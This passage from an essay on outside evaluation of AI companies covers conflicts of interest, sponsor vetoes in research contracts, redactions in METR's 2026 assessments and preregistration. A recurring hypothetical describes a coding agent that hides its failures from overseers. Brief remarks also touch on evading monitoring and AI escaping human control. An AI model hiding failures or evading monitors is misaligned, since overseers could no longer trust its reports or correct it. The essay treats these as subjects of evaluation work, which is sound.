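Evaluators could reply that excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would leave too few people able to do the work. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff. If METR excluded anyone who had ever worked at an AI company, had a close friend at one or shared an office with AI company employees, it might struggle to assemble a team.

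This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but most of Bak-Coleman's examples call for disclosure or for recusal from a particular assessment. Suppose five of an evaluator's 25 researchers left AI companies within the past four years, each from a different company. If the evaluator keeps each of them out of assessments of their former employer, it still has 24 researchers for each of those assessments. Even a rule that kept all five away from every AI company would leave 20. Someone with rare knowledge could also brief the team and answer its questions without deciding what the report concludes, much like the doctors on the heart panels.

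The shortage of eligible evaluators is most serious when the conflict is a friendship, because recusal for social ties could remove most of a team at once. In these cases, disclosure and review by outsiders may be the best available compromise.

AI evaluators should not rely on disclosure for every conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The result may not carry over fully to AI evaluators, who have reputations to protect and publish some of their evidence. But it is a reason to recuse people who own shares in the developer being evaluated or are negotiating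 a job there, because these conflicts are large and a colleague can usually take over.

The Forum's letter concedes that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluation effective. The Forum could start by adding questions to the AEF-1 checklist about past jobs, job negotiations, relatives' positions and large donors' holdings. It could ask these questions without losing any experts.

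## Publication rights and sponsor vetoes in research contracts

An evaluator whose staff have no ties to a company can still lose control of its findings by signing the company's contract. A publication right lets researchers publish whatever they find, and a sponsor veto lets the sponsor stop them. Many contracts state neither explicitly, so researchers have to work out from several clauses whether the sponsor can block publication.

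### The main clauses

In the hypothetical study of the coding agent, the contract between the company and the institute would probably cover most of the subjects below, but the wording of each clause matters more than its heading.

| Clause | Wording that leaves the institute free to publish | Wording that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Data ownership | The institute owns its results and keeps copies | The company owns all data and can demand every copy |
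| Advance review | The company may comment, and the institute decides what to change | The institute must make the changes the company asks for |
| Patent delay | The company gets a fixed number of days to file an application | The company may delay publication to protect its "interests", with no limit |
| Confidentiality | The institute keeps secret what the company gave it in confidence | The institute keeps secret everything the study produces |
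| Approval of the manuscript | The institute needs no approval | The company must consent in writing |
| Early termination | The company may stop paying, but the institute can publish what it has | The company may stop the study for any reason and take the unfinished work |

Sponsors have good reasons for some of these clauses. Advance review can catch factual errors and trade secrets. In many countries an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent loses the right to one, so a company needs time to file.

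Sponsors need only short, fixed periods to comment on a report or file a patent application. The University of California allowed sponsors 30 days to comment, plus 60 days if they wanted to file a patent application. Under such terms, an institute that delivers its report on 1 March can publish on 31 March, or on 30 May if there is a patent to file. If the institute needs the sponsor's approval, the sponsor can block the report by not replying. The deadline also needs a fixed starting point. If the 30 days restart with every revised draft, a sponsor can delay the report for years by repeatedly asking for changes.

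Termination can work as a veto even if the contract promises freedom to publish. Suppose the institute's monthly updates to the company show, halfway through the study, that the agent has already hidden 60 failures. The company ends the contract without giving a reason and takes the data. The institute may still publish, but it has only half a study, no data and no money to finish. Sponsor ownership of the data can have the same effect after a study is complete, because researchers without the data can't check a result or answer a critic.

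### Betty Dong and Boots

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid drug Synthroid, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare it with three competitors. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by its maker's claim that other versions were not equivalent. Flint and Dong both expected the study to support that claim.

The contract Dong signed in 1988 specified that her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The university prohibited such clauses but had no general requirement for central review of these contracts until 1993, and nobody stopped this one. Dong thought the clause was routine, according to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), a *JAMA* editorial by one of the journal's deputy editors.

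By the end of 1990 Dong had sent Boots, which had taken over Flint, results showing that all four drugs were equivalent. Boots spent the next four years attacking the study's choice of patients, laboratory tests, statistics and ethics, and complained to UCSF's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor problems, and in August 1994 UCSF told Boots that there was no reason to suppress the paper.

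A university lawyer had told Dong that she should not have signed the clause but that it was unlikely to cause trouble. She sent the paper to *JAMA*, which planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. By then the university had a new lawyer, and Boots was looking for a buyer for its drug business. The university advised Dong to withdraw the paper and said that it would not defend the researchers if Boots sued. She withdrew it twelve days before publication.

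In March 1995 the chemical company BASF bought the business for $1.4 billion and merged it into its subsidiary Knoll. Company scientists then published a reanalysis of Dong's data that reached the opposite conclusion and did not credit her team. The reanalysis appeared in a journal where one of these scientists was an associate editor.

The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the affair in April 1996. That November the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that Knoll had broken the law in promoting Synthroid, and Knoll agreed to stop blocking the paper. *JAMA* published it in April 1997, more than six years after Boots had received the results. Dong's team estimated that switching to the other versions could save $356 million a year. *The Nation* reports that Knoll offered close to $100 million to settle a class action by Synthroid users, which is less than a third of one year's estimated savings,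 so the veto may well have been profitable.

UCSF concluded that the signed contract overrode Dong's general right to publish. Rennie argues that UCSF could have asked a court whether the clause was valid, since Boots knew that university researchers have a duty to publish. Nobody can know how a court would have ruled, but because the university refused to defend its researchers, Boots could enforce the veto without going to court.

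### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

People with the inherited blood disease thalassemia major need regular transfusions, which leave harmful amounts of iron in the heart and liver. The standard drug for removing the iron required burdensome infusions under the skin. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, an alternative that patients could take by mouth. Canada's Medical Research Council declined to fund a larger trial on its own but suggested that she reapply with an industrial partner. Her colleague Gideon Koren approached the drug maker Apotex.

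*The Olivieri Report*, from a 2001 inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers, examines Apotex's contracts for two of Olivieri's trials. In April 1993 Olivieri and Koren signed an agreement with Apotex, which would pay $128,000 a year towards a trial comparing the two drugs. Apotex could control any communication of the data during the trial and for a year after it ended, which University of Toronto policy allowed. An October 1995 contract for Olivieri's earlier, long-term trial had no confidentiality clause. Each contract let Apotex end the trial it covered at any time.

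In early 1996 Olivieri concluded from the long-term trial that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disagreed, but the hospital's research ethics board accepted that she had to tell the patients. When she moved to do so, Apotex ended both trials on 24 May and threatened legal action if she informed patients or anyone else. The more liberal contract gave her little protection because Apotex could still stop the trial, and because she had other agreements with the company that did contain confidentiality clauses.

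In February 1997 she found evidence of a second risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring. Despite further threats, she told her patients and the regulators about it. Koren, who still received research money from Apotex, published findings that the drug was effective and safe. He did not disclose the funding or mention the risks she had identified.

The university's dean of medicine persuaded Apotex to resume supplying the drug to some patients and asked it to stop the threats, but the threats continued. CAUT found that the university did nothing further to defend Olivieri's academic freedom until early 1999. For most of this period the university was discussing a large donation with Apotex. In spring 1998 they agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. They suspended the talks that autumn, after the dispute became public, and resumed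 them in 1999. That year the university's president wrote to the prime minister, at Apotex's request, about drug patent rules the company opposed, and later apologised. The prospective donation gave the university a reason to avoid a conflict with Apotex, though this does not prove that it caused the university's inaction.

The hospital was more hostile to Olivieri. It commissioned a review by Arnold Naimark, a former university president. According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, the review found that she had failed to protect her patients adequately. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of its programme for inherited blood disorders. Later that month the university's president mediated an agreement that restored her authority and promised her financial support if Apotex sued her.

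The 2001 inquiry rejected Naimark's criticisms, though it thought Olivieri and Koren should have refused to sign the 1993 contract without changes. In *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, Thompson, Baird and Downie discuss later decisions by three independent bodies and record Olivieri's exoneration. The later decisions matter because the teachers' association exists partly to defend academic freedom, so its inquiry might seem predisposed to favour her.

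Apotex called the dispute a scientific disagreement, and Europe granted deferiprone a restricted licence in 1999. The inquiry replied that Olivieri did not have to be right about the drug. An investigator with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk must tell participants, because otherwise their consent to continue is not informed.

In 2001 the University of Toronto and its hospitals announced they would prohibit confidentiality clauses that could deter researchers from disclosing risks. Naylor (2002), then Toronto's dean of medicine, wrote in *The deferiprone controversy* that the institutions were making steady progress on the inquiry's recommendations. However, a duty to disclose risks is narrower than a right to publish. Dong had found that an expensive drug was no better than its rivals, and a sponsor could argue that this finding did not reveal a risk to anyone's health.

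### Coca-Cola's right to terminate

Coca-Cola states publicly that it has no right to prevent publication of the health research it funds. In *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) compared this statement with the company's contracts. US Right to Know, a campaign group that Ruskin co-directs, sent 129 freedom-of-information requests to public bodies in five countries. The 87,013 pages it received contained only five research agreements, all with North American universities and all older than the principles Coca-Cola published in 2016.

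Most of the contract wording supported Coca-Cola's statement. Researchers could generally reject the company's comments on drafts unless the comments concerned confidential information. The University of South Carolina's agreement limited publication delays for patents and other proprietary interests to 120 days. But Coca-Cola could end that study on 15 days' notice without giving a reason.

A 2012 agreement with Pennington Biomedical Research Center in Louisiana, for a study of drinks during exercise, gave Coca-Cola more power. If the company ended the study early, the centre had to return all copies of the company's data and hand over its unfinished work. Both sides had to approve in writing any paper published before the final report, so Coca-Cola could block earlier papers, and it could also end the study before the report was finished. Steele told Times Higher Education that a sponsor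 with such rights could threaten to stop a study and take the data if researchers rejected its comments.

Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used its rights this way. The company did end one South Carolina programme with little or no explanation, but nothing in the emails connected this to unwelcome findings. Five agreements are too few to show what is typical, and researchers who gave in to an unspoken threat might have left no record of it. Coca-Cola repeated to The BMJ (2019) that it has no right to prevent publication, which roughly matches the wording of the contracts but leaves out other powers they give the company.

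Coca-Cola's draft grant agreement with the University of Toronto would have let the company "review and approve (or reject)" any communication about the grant. John Sievenpiper, a professor there, objected that this was very restrictive for a supposedly unrestricted grant. After some discussion, the company agreed to replace the veto with a mutual promise to consult in good faith. It may have been more flexible because it already had a relationship with Sievenpiper.

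### How common the clauses are

In 2004 Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert surveyed the officials who negotiate trial contracts at American medical schools, and 107 of 122 schools took part. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005) reports that about 85 per cent of respondents would refuse to let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. More would accept less obvious forms of control. Half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, 24 per cent would let it insert its own statistical analyses, and 41 per cent would let it bar researchers from sharing data with others after the trial.

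These answers describe policies, and Dong's university also had a good policy. Trial protocols, the plans that researchers submit to ethics committees, are better evidence of what researchers agree to. *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, the Danish version of a 2006 paper by Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, examined 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 had other constraints. In 16 trials the sponsor could see data as they came in, and in 16 more it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. None of the published articles mentioned any of this. A second sample of 44 protocols, from 2004, had similar constraints.

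Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, studied 647 trials with industry involvement that six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. The protocols for 456 of them mentioned an agreement on publication. In 393 of these (86 per cent), the company could block a manuscript or at least review it.

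The 86 per cent figure is a poor measure of how common vetoes were. It combines rights to block publication with rights to comment on it, because many protocols were too ambiguous for the researchers to separate the two. A 30-day review therefore counts the same as an outright ban. This helps explain how 85 per cent of American schools could say they refused vetoes at around the same time.

In *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) examined 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. Researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments in 13 trials and could ignore them in 14. Sponsors could delay publication in half of the trials. Of the 32 trials fully sponsored by industry, the company could stop 23 for any reason. It owned the data in 19 of the 32, and researchers clearly owned the data in none.

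Many researchers don't know what their contracts say about confidentiality. In the survey *Investigator experiences with financial conflicts of interest in clinical trials*, 56 per cent of trial investigators with industry contracts said that all of them contained restrictive confidentiality clauses, and 19 per cent weren't sure. For contracts without industry money, the figures were 29 and 36 per cent.

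### How often funders suppress findings

A sponsor that holds a veto might never use it. Kasenda and colleagues found published articles for 61 per cent of the trials whose protocols gave the company a right of review or veto, and for 72 per cent of those without constraints on publication. Only 39 trials had no constraints, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Researchers rather than companies also took formal responsibility for most of those 39, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

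For *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers who had published 208 trials of programmes to improve diet, exercise or sexual health or to reduce smoking, drinking or drug use. They received answers about 104 of the trials. The survey listed seven kinds of interference by funders, such as asking a researcher to change a conclusion or leave out a finding. Of the 98 people who answered these questions, 18 reported at least one kind. The most common, reported by 9 per cent, was a funder's reluctance to see unfavourable results published.

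Half of those 18 had funding from government bodies whose main role isn't research, such as health departments. Nobody with industry or philanthropic funding reported interference, but this doesn't show that companies behave better than governments, because the survey may have included few researchers with such funding. The findings support offering public funders the same contract terms as companies, especially since many Australian government agreements require approval before publication.

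The true rate is very uncertain. It would be 9 per cent if none of the non-respondents had experienced interference, and 59 per cent if all of them had. The survey also sampled published trials, so it could not count cases where a funder had stopped publication completely. But it did count even "a little" reluctance, which is much weaker than a veto.

Rennie cites an older survey of 2,100 American life scientists, in which almost a fifth had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of these, 28 per cent (about 5 per cent of everyone surveyed) did so to slow the spread of undesired results, though some may have wanted the delay themselves.

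### Journal rules, university terms and public contracts

No study seems to have shown that any remedy reduces suppression. Several have at least tested whether contracts and disclosure improved.

In September 2001 the editors of leading medical journals said they would refuse papers from studies in which the sponsor alone controlled the data or could withhold publication. Soon afterwards a team at Duke University surveyed 108 American medical schools about their contracts for trials run at several sites. At the median school, only 1 per cent of agreements required that authors have access to all the trial data, according to Duke Health. The schools had had little time to respond to the editors, but later Danish figures are also discouraging. Some constraint on publication appeared in 91 per cent of protocols from 1994 and 1995, 93 per cent of those from 2004, and 91 per cent of fully sponsored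 trials from 2012 and 2013. The samples are small, and because even a harmless right to comment counts as a constraint, vetoes could have become rarer without changing the totals.

Editors also have trouble enforcing their rules because they rarely see the contract. Kasenda and colleagues found 25 articles that suggested the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained restrictions. Journals also can't do anything about papers that are never submitted.

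Universities can also protect researchers before anyone signs, by setting minimum contract terms. Dong's case shows that universities need a central office to check each contract, and Olivieri's shows that the terms themselves can be too weak. UCSF later had more success with a better contract. In 2000 its researchers refused to let the company Immune Response insert its own analyses into a paper with negative findings on its AIDS vaccine. The company withheld some of the data and took legal action for $7 million. The researchers published anyway, and the dispute ended after the university counterclaimed that the contract allowed publication. This is only one case, but it suggests that a written right is most useful when an institution will pay to defend it. A small AI safety institute would need legal insurance or a reserve to cover that expense.

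Universities that insist on strict terms may lose work to those that don't, or to commercial research firms that have no duty to publish. CAUT recommended that public research funders require strict terms of every institution they support, so that a company could not find a more lenient university. This requirement would not cover commercial research firms that need no public money.

Steele and colleagues want journals to publish the research agreement alongside each industry-funded paper. Readers could then check whether an "unrestricted" grant really was unrestricted, and a researcher negotiating with a company could point to better terms it had accepted elsewhere. But readers would learn nothing about a study the sponsor stopped, because its contract would be published only with a finished paper. An institute could avoid this by publishing each contract when it signs, with prices and trade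 secrets removed. Steele and colleagues also ask companies to publish complete lists of the studies they have terminated. A company could leave out the embarrassing ones, so the institute should also keep the right to announce that a study has ended and who ended it.

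## What AI companies let outside evaluators publish

Unlike a medical researcher, an evaluator inside an AI company can't reasonably insist on publishing everything she finds, because she may see security weaknesses and training methods that the company has good reason to keep secret. Instead, she negotiates the company's redaction right, a contract term that lets it remove specified information from a report before publication. METR has worked under at least three sets of terms, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 proposes a fourth. The table lists them from most to least restrictive.

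| Terms | What the company can keep from the public | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR's early pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic | Everything, under non-disclosure agreements | Nothing without the company's consent |
| METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, 20 October 2026 | Any part of the review, or all of it | METR disclosed Anthropic's veto and reported that Anthropic had removed nothing |
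| METR's assessment of Anthropic, 5 November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| The Forum's letter (a proposal) | Limited redactions only | Methods, access and terms |

### Secret pilots and an unused veto

In its first pilots, METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, so readers depended on the company to describe a test's limits, and a company could advertise the test without doing so. OpenAI did describe them, acknowledging in its safety document for GPT-4 that the testers could not train the model further and never had the final version.

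As of October 2026, METR could publish a review with Anthropic's permission. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal August version of that report. Anthropic removed nothing from the review. After Anthropic commented, METR clarified some wording and improved a point of method but kept its conclusions. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new programme for evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms.

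Anthropic deserves some credit for not using its veto, but this is weak evidence of how it would treat a damaging review. Readers see only the reviews that no company vetoed, and an evaluator whose review is blocked may be unable to reveal that it ever existed.

In its earlier report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered February and March 2026, METR gave readers a more useful assurance. It wrote that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore treat the published evidence as roughly complete.

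### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November assessment examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". The access included Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

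Anthropic did not pay METR for the work but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to list on the stock market.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

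METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help rival developers speed up their work. METR found some of the redacted material hard to describe without revealing it. Its report includes a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and METR says the table and its notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

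According to Mowshowitz, the material Anthropic removed included the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop progress from accelerating, such as a shortage of computing power. METR reported that it had seen no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further. That may be the most worrying conclusion in the assessment, and readers largely have to trust METR on it.

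Anthropic had less formal power over the November assessment than over the October review, yet it withheld far more. The October reviewers had read one document, while the November team had seen how Anthropic develops its models. Evaluators with deeper access have more to report, including more that the company may want to remove, so the contract terms alone don't show how much evidence the public will get.

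### What readers could still check

METR's published case relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found the index rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Because METR published these alternatives, readers can see that the true figure could easily be well below two.

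However, outsiders can't fully repeat the calculation because they have no access to Anthropic's internal models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. The acceleration becomes clear when the internal models are included.

METR's work also let readers compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. The public wording was consistent with that estimate but left out how close it was to two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".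 METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such measures to decide when a risk needs more attention. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted the figures because they were private, but it let them appear. This is fairly good evidence that it did not simply redact whatever embarrassed it, though it doesn't show that every redaction was necessary.

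Readers depend on METR's judgement of the redacted evidence. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together, so another competent team might have drawn a different conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they probably didn't just read their earlier views into the evidence. But readers can't check how the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic weighed the redacted material.

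### The terms Anthropic and OpenAI have announced

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not make public all the information relevant to its safety work, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to examine this material themselves and then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks with the public. In the November assessment, the public got much more of the conclusions than of the evidence.

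OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover publication, disputes and conversations with employees. They include "responsible disclosure periods", which normally give a company time to fix a fault before outsiders learn how to exploit it. The assessors, who agreed terms with OpenAI for their own projects, provide more detail.

Apollo Research has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers an essential part of the pilot. It will publish two reports. According to its statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction is sensible but will be hard to enforce, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. A company that dislikes a finding will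 therefore usually have an acceptable reason to object to the evidence for it.

Apollo Research also can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety test. Apollo could look for the test records or ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI declined and Apollo found no records, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what she had said.

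The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and from one employee's honest mistake. It also gives the company control over information that its employees may never have written down. NPR reports that Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an engineer who wants to report a problem in confidence may not want OpenAI to know that she has contacted the assessors.

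Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's alignment tests, but it accepted a restriction that METR did not face at Anthropic. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and they are not allowed to publish any results about such models. METR could hardly have published its November estimate under that rule, since the estimate relied on Anthropic's internal models. The rule is a serious weakness because a company's most capable models are often unreleased.

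Transluce got better terms on other points. It may say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. It can take disputes over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings, so someone outside the company's management will be able to act on what the public can't read. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the foundation's wealth consists mostly of OpenAI equity, and a body without such a stake would be more convincing in this role.

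### Trade secrets and evidence about risk

The companies have a strong case for some secrecy. A report that explained exactly how to evade a company's monitoring system could help an attacker, and one that described its training methods could help a competitor. Companies also invite evaluators voluntarily, and few would keep doing so if each visit exposed their trade secrets. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in November but accepts them if the report could not have been released otherwise.

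Anthropic's stated reason for those redactions serves both public safety and its own business. Its chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. Publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against that and would also reduce Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Outsiders can't tell which concern decided a particular redaction, and in many cases both would lead to the same decision.

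Cotra (2026) makes the main argument for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, about six weeks before the November assessment appeared. She argues that the science is not yet ready for evaluators to "verify" or "audit" AI companies. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are too imprecise to confirm or refute. An evaluator who says only that a company's practices are adequate is therefore giving an opinion on an open scientific question.

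Cotra wants outside evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. She expects AI companies to benefit too, because they could copy one another's safety practices. They rarely share these details privately because doing so with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could also help set safety standards.

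Her remaining argument is the most relevant to independence. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether a favourable one reflects a sound investigation or a lenient evaluator. If they have to explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can identify the lenient evaluators, and companies gain less by hiring them. Openness could therefore reduce the harm from companies choosing their own evaluators.

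Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and that companies will redact some intellectual property. She offers METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example of what is possible within those limits. The investigators published an account of their methods but not their prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. The November assessment fell well short of that standard.

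Both sides accept some redactions but disagree about which evidence is too dangerous or valuable to publish. Cotra wants companies to share details of how they train their models to behave well, which would mostly help rivals make theirs safer. Details of how a company speeds up research would help rivals move faster. The November assessment was about the speed of research, so much of the best evidence was probably also a trade secret. Anthropic therefore had a stronger case for redaction than it would for a study of how often its coding agents hide their failures.

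### What evaluators gain by disclosing redactions

If evaluators have the right to disclose redactions, they can keep readers from mistaking part of the evidence for all of it. Disclosure also gives companies a reason to redact less, because heavy redaction can bring embarrassing coverage. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public when METR announced that most of its best evidence was missing, and Brinsa mentioned the redactions in his headline. Legislators, too, can learn from disclosure that there is withheld material to ask for. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see the full assessment and endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic.

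Readers who know that evidence is missing still can't tell which conclusion it supported. Suppose an institute embedded in a company has ten pieces of evidence about the company's coding agent. Six suggest that the agent often hides failures, and four suggest that it rarely does. The company removes five of the six as confidential. The institute can still report that it had to leave out important evidence and that the agent probably hides failures often. But readers see one piece of evidence for this conclusion and four against it. They must either trust the institute over the evidence they can see or disregard its finding.

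Readers would be worse off if the company could edit the conclusion as well as remove evidence, because the remaining evidence would lead most of them to the opposite view. An evaluator that can't win every point in a negotiation should therefore protect its freedom to state conclusions before it bargains over supporting detail. METR had that freedom in November, at least for its broadest conclusions about risk.

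Better contracts could reduce how much readers have to take on trust. A contract could list the only permitted grounds for redaction and require the company to give a written reason for each one. It could also make redactions expire, since a training detail that is valuable today may be worth little to a rival in a year. When evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator could read the full report and publish whether it agreed with the first. Anthropic was in early discussions with several more organisations in October, including Hugging Face, and could ask one of them to be the second evaluator for the November assessment.

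## Preregistration and registered reports

Researchers preregister a study by making a dated record of their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they know the results. Readers can later compare this plan with the report. Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose which results to report after seeing them. Such selection can benefit a company even if it has no power to redact the report.

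### How selective reporting produces false findings

Suppose an AI company pays researchers to compare a new version of its coding agent with the old one on eight measures, such as speed and how often each version hides a failure, and the two versions are in fact equally good. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5 per cent of the time. Each measure therefore has a 95 per cent chance of showing no significant difference. If the measures are independent, the chance that all eight do so is 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent, which leaves a 34 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

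About half of these false positives would favour the old version, and the company would be unlikely to advertise those. The chance of at least one false positive favouring the new version is 1 − 0.975⁸, or 18 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent if the researchers had chosen a single measure in advance. This chance would be lower if the measures tended to move together, and higher if the researchers could also try several analyses of each measure.

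Readers can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each measure, but only if they know about all eight and not just the one that succeeded. A threshold of 0.625 per cent per measure (5 divided by 8) brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5 per cent.

### What the plan fixes

A useful plan specifies the main outcome and how the researchers will treat ambiguous cases. If the plan for the hypothetical coding study had counted "essentially complete" as a claim of success, the institute could have cited the plan when refusing the company's request to drop those cases. The institute could still have agreed to drop them, but it would have had to tell readers why.

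Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2021), in *Pre-registration*, write that preregistration solves the problem of false positives from "p-hacking", or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They add that it can't solve hidden confounds. If a new agent ran on faster computers than an old one, researchers who followed their plan perfectly would still credit the agent with gains that came from the computers.

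Preregistration doesn't stop journals from preferring exciting results. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) describe registered reports, a format proposed in 2012 that prevents this by splitting peer review into two stages. Researchers first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can ask for changes before the researchers carry out the study, and the journal then either rejects it or promises to publish it whatever the results. After the study is finished, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that their conclusions fit the data, but the editor can't reject the paper because the result is dull or unwelcome.

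A journal's promise to publish a registered report binds only the journal. A company whose contract lets it veto publication could still stop the researchers from submitting the finished paper, so they also need a right to publish.

### Large heart trials before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

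Selective reporting could explain much of the change. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome. If they had been free to promote those outcomes, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin tested several other explanations for the decline. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so they did not face tougher comparisons. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and the government institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the decline.

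Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year the American trial registry opened. Registration could discourage those researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it came too late to show what they had originally planned.

### Does registration reduce the sponsor's advantage?

The heart trials don't show whether registration limits a funder's influence. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, offers better evidence. She collected trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different funders tested the same pairs of drugs. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of the three with other funding.

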